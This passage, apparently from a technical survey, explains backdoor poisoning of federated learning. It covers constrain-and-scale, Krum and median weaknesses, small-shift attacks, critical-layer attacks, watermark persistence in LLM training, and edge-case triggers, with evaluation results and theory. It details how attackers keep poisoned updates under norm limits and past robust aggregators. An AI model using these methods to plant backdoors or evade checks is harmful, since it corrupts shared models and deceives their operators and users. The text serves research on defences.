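L_class is the usual classification error. The attacker's batches mix ordinary and backdoor examples, so this term covers both the main task and the backdoor. L_ano measures how anomalous the model would look to the server, for example by its distance from the shared model or by 1 minus the cosine just described. The attacker trains until the error on the backdoor examples is low enough and then scales up the result.

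The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much backdoor accuracy the attacker gives up to make the update look normal. At α = 1 the attacker ignores the detector, while at α = 0 the best solution is to return the shared model unchanged, which looks normal but contains no backdoor. The method assumes that the attacker knows which detector the server uses. This is a standard assumption in security research because secret methods tend to leak.

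The appendix to the 2018 paper reports tests of several detectors on the word-prediction task. Constrain-and-scale reached higher backdoor accuracy than the simpler train-and-scale against the cosine check, but train-and-scale did better against a check on norms alone. Its unconstrained training makes the largest changes to the weights that matter most for the backdoor, so the attack depends less on the scaling afterwards.

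Accuracy checks also failed when the attacker controlled five of the 100 participants in a round. Each could then scale its update less, and the submitted models did about as well on ordinary text as honest ones. But evading the checks depended on the trigger sentence. Some sentences needed hardly any change to the shared model, while others couldn't reach 100% backdoor accuracy without a conspicuous change.

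The norm of the update depends heavily on the words in the backdoor sentence. With a scaling factor of 80, planting "pasta from Astoria is delicious" required an update with a norm of 53.3. Replacing "delicious" with "amazing", which is about 100 times as common on Reddit, reduced the norm to 37.3, and replacing it with the rare "palatable" increased it to 89.5. Keeping "delicious" but changing "is" to the much rarer "tastes" halved the norm to 26.7. A backdoor that predicts a common word after an unusual beginning is therefore the easiest to hide from a norm check.

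These experiments test an informed attacker against one detector at a time. A server that combined several detectors would constrain the attacker more, because L_ano would need a penalty for each.

### Krum picks the most central update

Robust aggregation changes how the server combines updates so that outliers have less effect. Much of this research comes from the study of Byzantine failures, in which some machines in a network may send anything. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that no weighted sum of updates tolerates even one Byzantine participant. The algebra is the same as in model replacement. A participant who knows the other updates can choose their own so that the sum equals any value they want.

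Krum, an alternative to averaging updates, picks a single update and discards the rest. Suppose there are n participants, at most f of them dishonest, with n at least 2f + 3. For each update, the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances. It then picks the update with the lowest total.

In an example with seven participants, a single weight and f = 2, Krum compares each update with its three nearest neighbours. The five honest updates are −9, −4, 1, 5 and 9. If both attackers send 100, each scores above 17,000, and Krum picks the honest update of 1, which scores 105. But if both attackers send 3, each scores 0 + 4 + 4 = 8, while the best honest score is 24. Krum then picks the attackers' update because their two updates are identical, while the honest ones are spread out.

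When a model has millions of weights, an attacker doesn't need an accomplice to get a malicious update past Krum. Suppose all honest updates have length r and are at right angles to each other. The squared distance between any two of them is 2r². A malicious update of length s, at right angles to all of them, is at a squared distance of only r² + s² from each. If s is smaller than r, the malicious update is closer to every honest update than the honest updates are to one another, so Krum selects it. Krum is working as designed, because the average of many perpendicular updates is itself short, which puts a short update near the centre.

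Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this with 1,000 participants in a single round. The attacker submitted a backdoored model close to the shared one from every participant it controlled, and even with a tiny fraction of the participants, Krum was very likely to select it. The attacker also no longer had to scale anything, because Krum doesn't average. (Multi-Krum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates, brings back some dilution, but they consider it similarly vulnerable.)

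Krum's original guarantee covers attackers who want to stop training from working, not those who want to plant a backdoor, and it requires honest updates to agree closely. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) states this condition as a formula. With 51 participants and 12 attackers, the variance of honest gradients has to be less than about 1/551 of the squared length of their mean. The condition becomes harder to meet as the model converges, because the mean gradient shrinks while much of the noise remains.

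Newer analyses drop the condition and prove a weaker guarantee. Under the definition in *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026), the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average is at most κ times the honest updates' mean squared distance from that average. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves this bound for a slightly adapted Krum, with κ = 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)), or about 8.7 for n = 51 participants and f = 12 attackers. The bound easily holds when the rule outputs a backdoored update that is no further from the average than a typical honest one.

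### The median and what it throws away

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the participants' values for each weight. The trimmed mean drops the most extreme values for each weight and averages the rest. A single update multiplied by 100 has little effect on either, so both stop plain model replacement.

Combining users' updates by taking their median can discard the uncommon data that makes federated training useful. If only 5% of phone users type "Astoria", the other 95% send no change to the weights that represent the word, so the median change is zero. The model never learns the word, whether the people typing it are attackers or residents. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their word predictor with a median and no attacker, it reached 16.2% accuracy, about a sixth lower than the 19.3% it reached with averaging.

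Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, produced a more extreme case with handwritten digits. Half of the data belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. All participants were honest and drew on the same mixture of data, but models trained with Krum or either of two kinds of median learned only the two largest classes and stopped at 75% accuracy. The trimmed mean didn't have this problem. Karimireddy and colleagues advise caution with Krum and medians, especially for language tasks, where rare cases make up much of the data.

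In 2018, a second objection to the median was that the server had to see individual updates. Touat and colleagues have since largely removed this objection with a protocol that lets participants jointly find an approximate median. Under cryptographic protection, the participants repeatedly count how many values lie below some number, halving the range each time. The protocol was tested on networks of up to a million participants and tolerates just under a quarter of them being dishonest. Its output is still a median, so it tends to ignore minority values in the same way.

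### Small shifts inside honest variation

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attack can work with updates close to the honest ones, whereas Krum's designers expected an attacker's updates to be far from them. For each weight, the honest participants' values vary slightly around a mean, with standard deviation σ. The attacker shifts many weights, each by a small multiple z of its σ, so that no single weight looks unusual. All the attacker's participants send the same values. If everyone's data comes from the same distribution, the attacker can estimate the mean and σ from its own participants alone.

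To plant a backdoor, the attacker trains on backdoor examples with a penalty for leaving this range, and finally moves any weight that is still outside back to the edge. In the main experiment, 12 of 51 participants were dishonest and z was just 0.2. The trigger was a bright square in the top left corner of a picture, and the target was class 0. The models had 96.1% accuracy on handwritten digits and 59.6% on CIFAR-10 without an attack. With it, the results were as follows (all figures are percentages):

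| Aggregation | Backdoor, digits | Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Main task, digits | Main task, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 36.9 | 7.3 | 96.0 | 59.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 100 | 80.7 | 95.3 | 55.6 |
| Krum | 100 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 52.5 |
| Bulyan | 99.9 | 84.3 | 95.3 | 51.9 |

Plain averaging did best by a wide margin. It averages the attackers' shift of 0.2σ over all 51 participants, which leaves less than 0.05σ. Krum passes on the entire shift whenever it picks a malicious update. Bulyan, the leading defence at the time, first uses Krum repeatedly to choose 27 of the 51 updates, which may include all 12 malicious ones. For each weight, it then averages the three values nearest the median. Discarding most of the updates removes outliers, but it also leaves far fewer honest values to dilute the attackers' shift.

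Averaging isn't safe either. In another experiment on digits, with z = 1 and more emphasis on the backdoor, the model trained with plain averaging reached 100% backdoor accuracy. An attacker who doesn't know the server's rule has to guess how far to shift the updates, although Baruch and colleagues note that one malicious participant could target averaging while the others target robust rules.

The experiment also gave the attacker a large advantage, since almost a quarter of the participants were dishonest and took part in every round. Under the robust rules, main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, a drop that a server would probably notice if it could compare the results with an earlier honest run.

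### Changing only a few layers

An update can also be small because it leaves most of the model unchanged. In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of a network that holds the backdoor. They trained one clean and one backdoored copy of a small image classifier and swapped layers between them. Replacing a layer of the backdoored model with its clean version made almost no difference, except for one layer near the output, where it disabled the backdoor. Moving the backdoored version of that layer alone into the clean model transferred the backdoor. In larger networks, they also found that a small subset of the layers was enough.

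Their attack puts malicious weights only in these layers. For the rest of the model, it uses the average of several honestly trained copies, and it attacks fewer layers if a simulated check rejects the result. They tested it with 100 participants, ten of them dishonest, against Multi-Krum and FLAME, two defences that filter updates based on the distances between them.

On CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed data, Multi-Krum accepted 94% of the updates from the layer attack on a ResNet-18, but only 34% of honest updates and none from an ordinary data-poisoning attack. The layer attack's updates looked more normal than the honest ones because they were mostly an average. With unevenly distributed data, mean backdoor accuracy under Multi-Krum was 90% for the layer attack, compared with 4% for data poisoning, and main-task accuracy was about two percentage points lower.

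To test whether the choice of layers mattered separately from the disguise, Zhuang and colleagues attacked the same number of randomly chosen non-critical layers. FLAME accepted 98.5% of those updates too, but backdoor accuracy in a VGG-19 network was 3%, compared with 84% for the critical layers. In the ResNet-18 it was 46%, compared with 90%, so the backdoor there was less confined to particular layers.

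Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may not get an update scaled by a factor as large as 100 past a strict distance check, so the attacker can't rely on a single round. The critical layers in these experiments belong to image classifiers, and a backdoor in a large language model could be spread across its layers differently.

### A limit on the error in one round

The newest robust rules come with a much stronger guarantee than Krum or the median. For a rule that produces the aggregate A, it has the form

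‖A − μ‖ ≤ β·‖Σ‖^(1/2)

Here μ is the average of the honest updates, and ‖Σ‖ is their variance in the direction in which they differ most. Its square root is the standard deviation in that direction, so β is the number of honest standard deviations by which the attackers can move the result. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) calls a rule weak if β grows with the square root of the number of weights, as it does for the median and the trimmed mean. With a billion weights, that factor is above 30,000, so the guarantee is practically worthless. For strong rules, β doesn't depend on the number of weights.

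Strong aggregation rules look for malicious updates that push the average in the same direction. Suppose a share ε of the updates is malicious and moves the average by δ. Because the honest updates dilute them, the malicious ones must be about δ/ε away from the average. This adds roughly ε·(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. If 1 update in 15 is malicious, moving the average by 1 adds about 15 to the variance, which is easy to detect.

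The server therefore finds the direction of greatest variance, removes updates that lie far out along it, and repeats. Suppose it stops once no direction has more than C times the honest variance. Then δ²/ε is at most C‖Σ‖, so δ is at most √(Cε)·‖Σ‖^(1/2), which gives a β of order √ε.

Finding that direction used to be too slow for large models. Lee and colleagues' RandEigen rule first randomly compresses the updates into far fewer dimensions. According to *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025), it needs no advance estimate of the variance among honest updates, because it stops when the greatest remaining variance stabilises. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it neutralised ten different poisoning attacks, and it lowered accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack.

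The theorem behind RandEigen proves a weaker bound than √ε, though. When attackers make up less than a twelfth of participants, the bound is β = √20·(2/ε + 2). It doesn't depend on model size, but it grows as attackers become rarer, and with 2 attackers among 30 participants it is about 143 standard deviations. RandEigen's results in practice are therefore better evidence that it works than the proven bound is.

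Even a perfect √ε guarantee would limit only the distance between the aggregate and the honest average, not the effect a change of that size could have on the model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might bias each step very little and still reach its goal.

### Small errors that add up

Honest noise points in a different direction each round and partly cancels. If its typical size is s, the total after T rounds is about s√T. An attacker who always pushes the same way by b accumulates bT. With b a tenth of s, the two are equal after 100 rounds, and after 10,000 rounds the attacker's total is ten times the noise. (This assumes that honest training doesn't push back. If it does, the shift levels off, as it did with clipping.)

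Karimireddy and colleagues proved a theorem about aggregation rules without memory, which treat each round separately. Even on simple problems, attackers can keep such a rule from ever reaching the best solution, leaving an error of at least the order of δσ²/μ, where δ is the attackers' share, σ² is the variance of honest gradients and μ is the curvature of the problem. The theorem covers Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. However, it concerns the model's overall performance, and the paper treats backdoors as a separate problem.

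Their remedy uses information from earlier rounds. Each participant sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one. Averaging over ten rounds reduces the variance of honest updates by a factor of about ten but leaves an attacker's constant push unchanged, so the push stands out more. The server also limits how far each contribution can be from the previous round's aggregate, a method called centred clipping. With 5 attackers among 25 participants, this combination came close to the accuracy of training without an attack, including against the small shifts of Baruch and colleagues.

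Running averages make the aggregate change slowly from round to round, which helps the attacker. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) shows that an attacker can exploit this to keep pushing the model at right angles to the aggregate, in much the same direction each round. Centred clipping then lets these pushes accumulate. The defence also depends on recognising the same participant over many rounds, so it is of little use when phones take part only once.

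### Hidden marks in language-model training

The best test of slow accumulation in language models comes from CAMOMARK, a method with a benign purpose presented in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026). It lets participants mark their own data so that they can later check whether a model was trained on it. The adversary is the server, which uses robust aggregation to remove the marks.

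A text watermark uses a secret key to slightly bias a language model's word choices as it writes training text. A model trained on that text picks up some of the bias, and the key's owner can test for it. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a signal at least this strong in a model that never trained on the watermarked text.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three language models, with 410 million to 1 billion parameters, for 150 or 300 rounds. Two of the 30 participants trained on watermarked text. Under plain averaging, three of the four ordinary watermarks were easy to detect, with a p-value as low as 10⁻⁵⁹ for one on the Qwen model. RandEigen removed all three when the other participants trained on text written by people, and that p-value rose to 0.385, which is no evidence of a watermark. Two older strong rules, which can't achieve their theoretical guarantees at this scale,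 weakened the watermarks but left them detectable.

CAMOMARK keeps the marked text but adjusts how the participant computes its update, so that it resembles one from the participant's own unmarked data. A small but consistent trace of the mark remains in each round. Under RandEigen, tests for the mark gave p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 in all six combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen on a set of instructions and answers, p was 1.82×10⁻², with each test covering one participant's data, or 3.3% of the total. RandEigen let more of the marked updates through as training went on, because the shared model was gradually taking on the mark.

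Disguising the marked updates was difficult. Blending marked and unmarked updates in a fixed proportion worked in only one of the six cases. CAMOMARK failed when the participant estimated an honest update from the shared model instead of maintaining a separate model trained on its clean data.

With four marking participants, or 13.3% of the data, the p-value for Qwen fell to 5.11×10⁻¹¹. Much of that drop came from a change in the test, which pooled the participants' keys and data. Pooling alone lowered the p-value for the original two participants from 1.82×10⁻² to 4.86×10⁻⁷. The larger share is also above the one-twelfth for which RandEigen has a guarantee. More marked data didn't always help, since with three participants the mark in the smallest model was undetectable (p = 0.104).

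A detectable watermark is much weaker evidence than a working backdoor would be. The watermark test adds up tiny preferences over a large amount of text, all of which the participant trained on, so it can succeed even if no single answer from the model is noticeably different. A backdoor has to change a particular output by making the attacker's word more likely than every alternative whenever the trigger appears. A p-value measures confidence that some signal exists, not whether the signal is strong enough to do this.

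The experiment shows that, in a language model, a consistent signal can survive hundreds of rounds of the strongest practical filter. A direct test of the risk would keep the same set-up but replace the watermark with a harmless trigger phrase and measure backdoor accuracy. It would also need more varied data. In preliminary runs where participants had different mixtures of text, RandEigen sometimes rejected every update in a round, leaving the server with nothing to combine.

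## Backdoors on rare inputs

Even with clipping and filtering, much of the work of correcting a poisoned model depends on updates from honest participants. An attacker can avoid most of this correction by choosing a trigger that rarely appears in those participants' data. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea into the edge-case backdoor, which activates on natural but unusual inputs. Its subtitle, "Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning", is a reply to the title of Sun and colleagues' paper on clipping.

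### What counts as rare

Write P_X for the distribution that inputs come from. Wang and colleagues call a set of labelled examples (x, y) a p-edge-case set if

P_X(x) ≤ p for every x in the set

where p is some small number above zero. The definition says nothing about the labels y, so the attacker can choose them freely. It excludes p = 0 because inputs that could never come from the distribution are easier to detect than inputs that are merely unlikely. (The formula doesn't quite achieve this, since an input with probability 0 also satisfies P_X(x) ≤ p for any positive p.)

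Nobody knows P_X for photographs or handwriting, so the attacker has to estimate it. Wang and colleagues run ordinary examples through a trained classifier and record the activations of its second-to-last layer, a list of numbers that summarises each input. They then fit a Gaussian mixture to these activations, with one bell-shaped cluster per class. An input whose activations fall far from every cluster gets a low density and counts as rare. With a classifier for MNIST digits, the method gave much lower densities to the ARDIS digits, which Swedish priests wrote in church records in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

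This estimate measures how unusual an input is for one network, compared with the data the attacker fed into it. But whether a backdoor survives depends on how many honest participants hold such inputs with the correct label, and the attacker can't see their data.

### Three kinds of attacker

The weakest attacker in the paper can change only its own training data. It mixes rare, mislabelled examples with ordinary ones and follows the server's training procedure exactly.

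A stronger attacker can also change how it trains. It uses projected gradient descent to keep the norm of its update within a limit δ, which it sets low enough to avoid clipping.

The strongest attacker combines this with model replacement, so its update must fit within δ even after scaling. Sun and colleagues had already tested this combination, but the choice of inputs is new.

### Airliners as trucks and old sevens as ones

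Wang and colleagues built five edge-case sets by hand:

| Task | Participants | Rare inputs | Attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 200 | Southwest Airlines planes | truck |
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 3,383 | 7s from ARDIS | 1 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | people in traditional Cretan costume | a random class |
| Tweets (Sentiment140) | 1,948 | praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | negative |
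| Next word (Reddit) | 80,000 | sentences about Athens | an unflattering word |

The airliner experiment used 245 downloaded photographs, shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images. The attacker got 196 of them, and the other 49 were kept for testing. Each photograph was then rotated to make four images. The shared model started at 77.7% accuracy. In the digit task, the attacker mixed 66 of the old 7s with 100 ordinary digits.

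Without defences, the backdoors took hold when 0.5 to 1% of participants were malicious. (The paper presents most of its results as curves, without exact figures.) In the airliner task, the attack was weak when the attacker's data contained too few airliners or nothing but airliners. Wang and colleagues think data poisoning failed in earlier federated experiments because there were too few rare examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because only the attacker had green cars in the 2018 experiment and a single round of poisoning still failed. Repetition probably matters too.

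They then tested the airliner, digit and tweet attacks against five defences, with an attacker taking part in every tenth round. When the attacker could only poison data, clipping slowed the airliner attack but didn't stop it. The same was true of RFA, which replaces the average with the point that has the smallest total distance to all updates. Krum and Multi-Krum stopped the attack because training on the poisoned data moved the attacker's model too far from the others. In the tweet task, Krum stopped the data-poisoning attack but Multi-Krum didn't.

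The attackers who controlled their own training got past every defence. Krum made the attack easier because it adopts the one update it picks without averaging it with others. But the experimenters tuned the norm limit to each defence, and their original limit for the airliners had failed against Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA. An attacker on a real system would have to find a suitable limit without a simulator to test each attempt.

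Later tests gave more mixed results. Dao and colleagues compared edge-case backdoors with backdoors triggered by an ordinary pixel pattern, with 10% of participants malicious. The figures show mean backdoor accuracy, in per cent, over the last 30 of 300 rounds in which the attackers were active. The handwriting samples come from FEMNIST, which divides them by writer.

| Aggregation | Edge case, CIFAR-10 | Pixel pattern, CIFAR-10 | Edge case, handwriting | Pixel pattern, handwriting |
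|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 46.6 | 58.2 | 91.6 | 65.2 |
| Clipping | 46.8 | 48.9 | 93.8 | 66.9 |
| Median | 50.7 | 59.5 | 88.5 | 26.4 |
| Krum | 32.5 | 5.1 | 96.5 | 0.2 |
| Robust learning rate | 2.8 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

On handwriting, Krum blocked the pixel pattern almost completely but let the edge-case backdoor through. On CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, the edge-case backdoor was weaker than the pixel pattern, possibly because an unusual airliner still looks like the thousands of aeroplanes that honest participants label correctly, while an old-fashioned 7 already resembles a 1. Clipping barely affected the edge-case attack on either dataset. The robust learning rate, which reverses the direction of suspect changes, was the most effective defence by the end, but the edge-case backdoor still reached 100% on CIFAR-10 in at least one round.

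Huang and Yang (2026), in *TASER*, also report that Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA largely failed against the data-only attack when 20% of participants were malicious. Their defence transforms each update into frequencies, as image compression does, and passes on only the components that matter most for the main task. It kept backdoor accuracy below 20%, while main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 5%. But they describe the poisoned data as carrying a fixed trigger pattern, so it is unclear how far this tested rare natural inputs.

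### Less contradiction and less testing

Honest training does less to correct a backdoor when its trigger is rare. Suppose one participant in 1,000 has a correctly labelled example of the trigger, and the server draws 100 participants per round. Then fewer than one round in ten includes anyone whose data can counteract the backdoor, and that person's update is only one of the 100 being averaged.

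Using rare inputs also hides the backdoor from ordinary tests. If one input in 100,000 sets it off, a test set of 10,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing none. A model that gets every such input wrong loses only a thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* makes the same point about a bank that spot-checks a loan classifier on typical customers.

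The drawback is that the backdoor is seldom triggered. Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that the backdoor harms small groups of users whose inputs the model gets wrong every time.

Word prediction offers a rough measure of how much rarity saves the attacker. In their tests with "pasta from Astoria is delicious", Bagdasaryan and colleagues also replaced "is" with "looks", whose frequency lies between those of "is" and "tastes":

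| Last word of the trigger | Occurrences on Reddit | Norm of the update |
|---|---|---|
| is | 8,600,000 | 53.3 |
| looks | 250,000 | 45.7 |
| tastes | 11,000 | 26.7 |

They explain the pattern with Bayes' rule, treating the trigger as the prior and the target as the posterior. Almost any word can follow "is", and the model has learned from a great deal of ordinary text which words usually do. An update that makes the model predict "delicious" after "is" has to outweigh all that training. When the trigger ends in a rarer word, the update has less to outweigh because the model has seen fewer examples of what follows.

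A smaller norm helps directly against clipping. A bound of 15 would leave 56% of the update for "tastes" but only 28% of the update for "is". (Rarity also means that honest training changes the relevant weights less often, which makes the backdoor last longer.)

Frequency probably isn't the only cause, though. "Tastes" is also much more natural before "delicious", so the model may already have been close to the attacker's answer. Going from "is" to "looks" makes the word 34 times rarer and the update 14% shorter, but going from "looks" to "tastes" makes the update 42% shorter even though the word is only 23 times rarer. A cleaner test would use rare words unrelated to food.

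### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Wang and colleagues also give theoretical reasons to expect backdoors. Their main theorem says that a model with adversarial examples can also be given a backdoor. It concerns fully connected networks in which each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise (ReLU networks), and in which no layer's weight matrix has a norm above 1. The argument has three premises:

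1. There is a finite list of inputs, consisting of ordinary ones, D, and rare ones, D_edge.
2. At some layer l, the activations of all these inputs are linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others.
3. Every rare input has an adversarial example: a change shorter than ε makes the unmodified network give the attacker's label.

It follows that the attacker can replace the weights W of that one layer with new weights W′ that produce its label on every rare input and leave the output on every ordinary input unchanged. The replacement is also small:

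‖W − W′‖ ≤ ε·√|D_edge| / ρ

Here |D_edge| is the number of rare inputs, and ρ is the smallest singular value of the activation matrix. This value approaches zero as the activations approach linear dependence.

The proof specifies the new layer's output for each input. For an ordinary input, the new layer should output what the old layer did. For a rare input, it should output what the old layer would have produced for the adversarial version of that input. The later layers then receive the same values as they would from the adversarial example, so they give the attacker's label. These requirements form one linear equation per input, and independence guarantees a solution.

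Linear independence is a demanding premise because the layer's input dimension must be at least the number of listed inputs. Covering the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take an input dimension of at least 50,000, but the final layer of the network in the airliner experiment has an input dimension of 512. The conclusion also covers only the listed inputs, so a new photograph of the same plane might get the correct label.

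The third premise, about adversarial examples, matters less than the theorem's name suggests. Given independence, the attacker could create the backdoor without adversarial examples, by making the layer respond to every airliner as it responds to some real truck. Using them keeps the change in the weights small.

Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. That holds if a defence has to ensure that no backdoored weights exist nearby. The theorem doesn't cover the server's easier task of stopping participants from moving the model to those weights, or repairing it afterwards.

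A second inequality in the theorem gives a reason to pick rare inputs. The closer a rare input's activations are to those of an ordinary input, the larger the change this construction needs, because one layer must respond differently to nearly identical activations.

### How hard detection is in theory

The paper's first result on detection is about a defender who has the trained network f and a function g that gives the correct output for every input. Finding a backdoor then means deciding whether f and g differ anywhere. Wang and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard, so no fast method works in every case unless P = NP. They do this by translating 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each with three alternatives. The network outputs something positive at a satisfying assignment if there is one, and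 zero everywhere otherwise. With g set to zero, anyone who could always detect a difference between f and g could solve every 3-SAT problem.

That is a worst-case result. It doesn't show that networks trained on photographs are among the hard cases, and it counts every difference from g as a backdoor, including unintentional errors. A practical defender would settle for a method that finds most planted behaviour most of the time.

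Another proof uses two functions that differ only in a region so small that a gradient-guided search would almost never find it. Inputs are lists of n numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the functions differ only where the average exceeds a threshold. The published proof sets the threshold at 1/2 and bounds the region's probability by e^(−n/2). That bound is wrong, because by symmetry half of all inputs have an average above 1/2. A threshold of 3/4 repairs the argument and gives a bound of e^(−n/8), which is less than one in 10^42 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels.

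But if pixels are drawn uniformly at random, every real picture is astronomically improbable, including pictures of ordinary aeroplanes. A defender would search among real pictures, and Southwest planes are easy to find at an airport even though they are rare in CIFAR-10.

Cryptographers have proved much stronger results, but for attackers with much more control. One construction in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* hides a digital signature check in a classifier. Someone who can only query the models and doesn't have the key cannot feasibly find any input on which the backdoored and original models differ. Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights is harder. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters (2026)* notes that the original proof that this can be done covers only single-layer networks with random weights, and that an extension to arbitrary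 networks relies on a form of code obfuscation that is still impractical.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deep networks, but the first layer has to be random and frozen, and the attacker has to generate that layer's randomness. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. A participant in federated learning starts from weights that someone else chose, and its update is averaged with others, so none of these proofs covers this situation.

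Some results also favour the defender. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who install a trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned data. Any training procedure that teaches a model the rule must learn it from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both attacker and defender could learn a rule with a simple secret key, but neither could learn one with a cryptographically hard key.

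The proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which Kaneko notes are hard to get when triggers are sparse. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation (2024)* studies a related game in which the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. In that game, defence with limited computing power is easier than learning, except for models complex enough that their workings can be hidden. An edge-case attacker instead picks a trigger because it favours the attack, so this result doesn't apply either.

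### Borderline cases

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when honest participants also hold the rare input. They compared attackers holding all, half and a tenth of the rare examples, with honest participants holding the rest, correctly labelled. The attack weakened in all five tasks as the attacker's share fell, but it was still fairly strong at half. This is consistent with how often the server would select those honest participants. If ten of 200 participants have correctly labelled airliners and the server draws ten participants per round, about four rounds in ten include at least one of them. The backdoor's chance of success depends on those ten participants, whether or not the value of p means the input still counts as an edge case.

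A made-up string, such as "florbish teacup", gives the attacker both advantages in full, because no honest text contradicts it and no ordinary test contains it. It fits the formula for an edge case, but the stated exclusion of p = 0 rules it out, and it isn't a natural input in any sense. Any traveller can set off a backdoor by photographing a Southwest plane, whereas somebody has to know about the florbish teacup and type it. A service that screens its inputs for gibberish might also catch the string, but that screening does nothing to make the update look suspicious during training.

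A phone keyboard might have a few hundred users who write in Shetland dialect, where "peerie" means small. Their updates strengthen words and spellings that hardly anyone else uses. When a server measures distances between updates, theirs look much like those of an attacker who is teaching the model something false about "peerie". A filter strict enough to block the attacker may also block the Shetland users' updates, and the keyboard would then keep correcting their spelling.

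### The fairness objection to filtering

The experiments support this worry. When Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled Southwest planes to ten honest participants, Krum never selected any of their updates. Multi-Krum selected them only when several of the ten were in the same round, so that there were other similar updates.

They also measured how a defence affects accuracy, in a test with 90 participants who all took part in every round. One honest participant had 588 extra, correctly labelled photographs of WOW Airlines planes. They measured fairness as the lowest accuracy on any participant's data divided by the highest, which is 1 if the model serves everyone equally well. Krum kept the backdoor out but also rejected the WOW participant's updates, so the model misclassified those planes and the ratio was poor. Without a defence, the ratio improved but the backdoor got in.

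The test is severe. An equal share of CIFAR-10 is about 555 images, so more than half of this participant's data showed a single airline. Krum also discards 89 of 90 updates per round, whatever they contain. But *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning (2024)* describes other work in which robust methods also mistook minority groups' updates for attacks. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning (2024)*, which develops such methods, concedes that they may discard minority perspectives and calls the trade-off between inclusivity and robustness fundamental.

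One reply is that leaving the filter out doesn't protect minorities either. Edge-case backdoors target inputs that few people hold, so Shetlanders would be especially exposed to an attacker who chooses what their keyboard suggests after "peerie". This is a fair point about the stakes, but it still leaves them with a bad keyboard, with or without the filter.

Much of the harm that defences do to dialect speakers comes from rejecting whole updates. Clipping excludes nobody, so these speakers keep some influence in every round, but it is among the weaker defences against edge-case backdoors. Adding noise excludes nobody either, but in the airliner task it reduced accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes more than on ordinary pictures. What a model learns from rare examples seems to depend on small differences that noise easily obscures.

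The server could also try to tell rare data from false data, but error alone can't separate them. *FedPCA (2025)* explains that participants with rare data and participants with wrong labels both show higher error than the rest. Giving them more weight amplifies the wrong labels, and giving them less throws away the rare data. *FedTilt (2025)* reports fairness and robustness together, but on a toy problem with two participants and no attacker, where the outliers are noisy data points.

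Detectors that look for backdoors more directly also reject honest participants' updates. One that Dao and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 caught 99% of malicious updates in the edge-case attack, but 86% of the updates it rejected were honest. A tenth of all participants were malicious, so rejecting every update would have produced about the same results.

The most promising way to resolve this conflict is to test how an update changes the model's predictions. The WOW participant and the attacker both had unusual pictures of planes, but the attacker labelled them as trucks. A server with a few dozen correctly labelled pictures of airliners could have told their updates apart. Similarly, a few sentences from willing Shetlanders would show whether an update makes the keyboard better or worse at their dialect. This removes the conflict only for groups the server's operators have thought of, and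 it requires collecting some of the data that federated learning was meant to leave on people's phones.

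## Why backdoors fade, and changing rarely updated weights to make them last

A backdoor that gets past the server's checks still has to survive later training. After the attacker leaves, honest participants keep updating the model, and backdoor accuracy usually falls within tens or hundreds of rounds. A rare trigger slows the decline because few honest updates counteract the backdoor. An attacker can also slow the decline by putting the backdoor in weights that honest training seldom changes.

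### What erases a backdoor

Zhang and colleagues explain fading with a model in which the attacker has changed only one weight. The backdoor works for as long as that weight stays near the attacker's value. Honest participants know nothing about it, but if the ordinary task uses the same weight, any of their updates may push it back. The chance that the backdoor is still there therefore falls with every round. If each round has a 5% chance of undoing the change, the backdoor will more likely than not be gone after 14 rounds. If the chance is 1%, that takes 69 rounds. (With a fixed chance per round, this is a simple Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one.)

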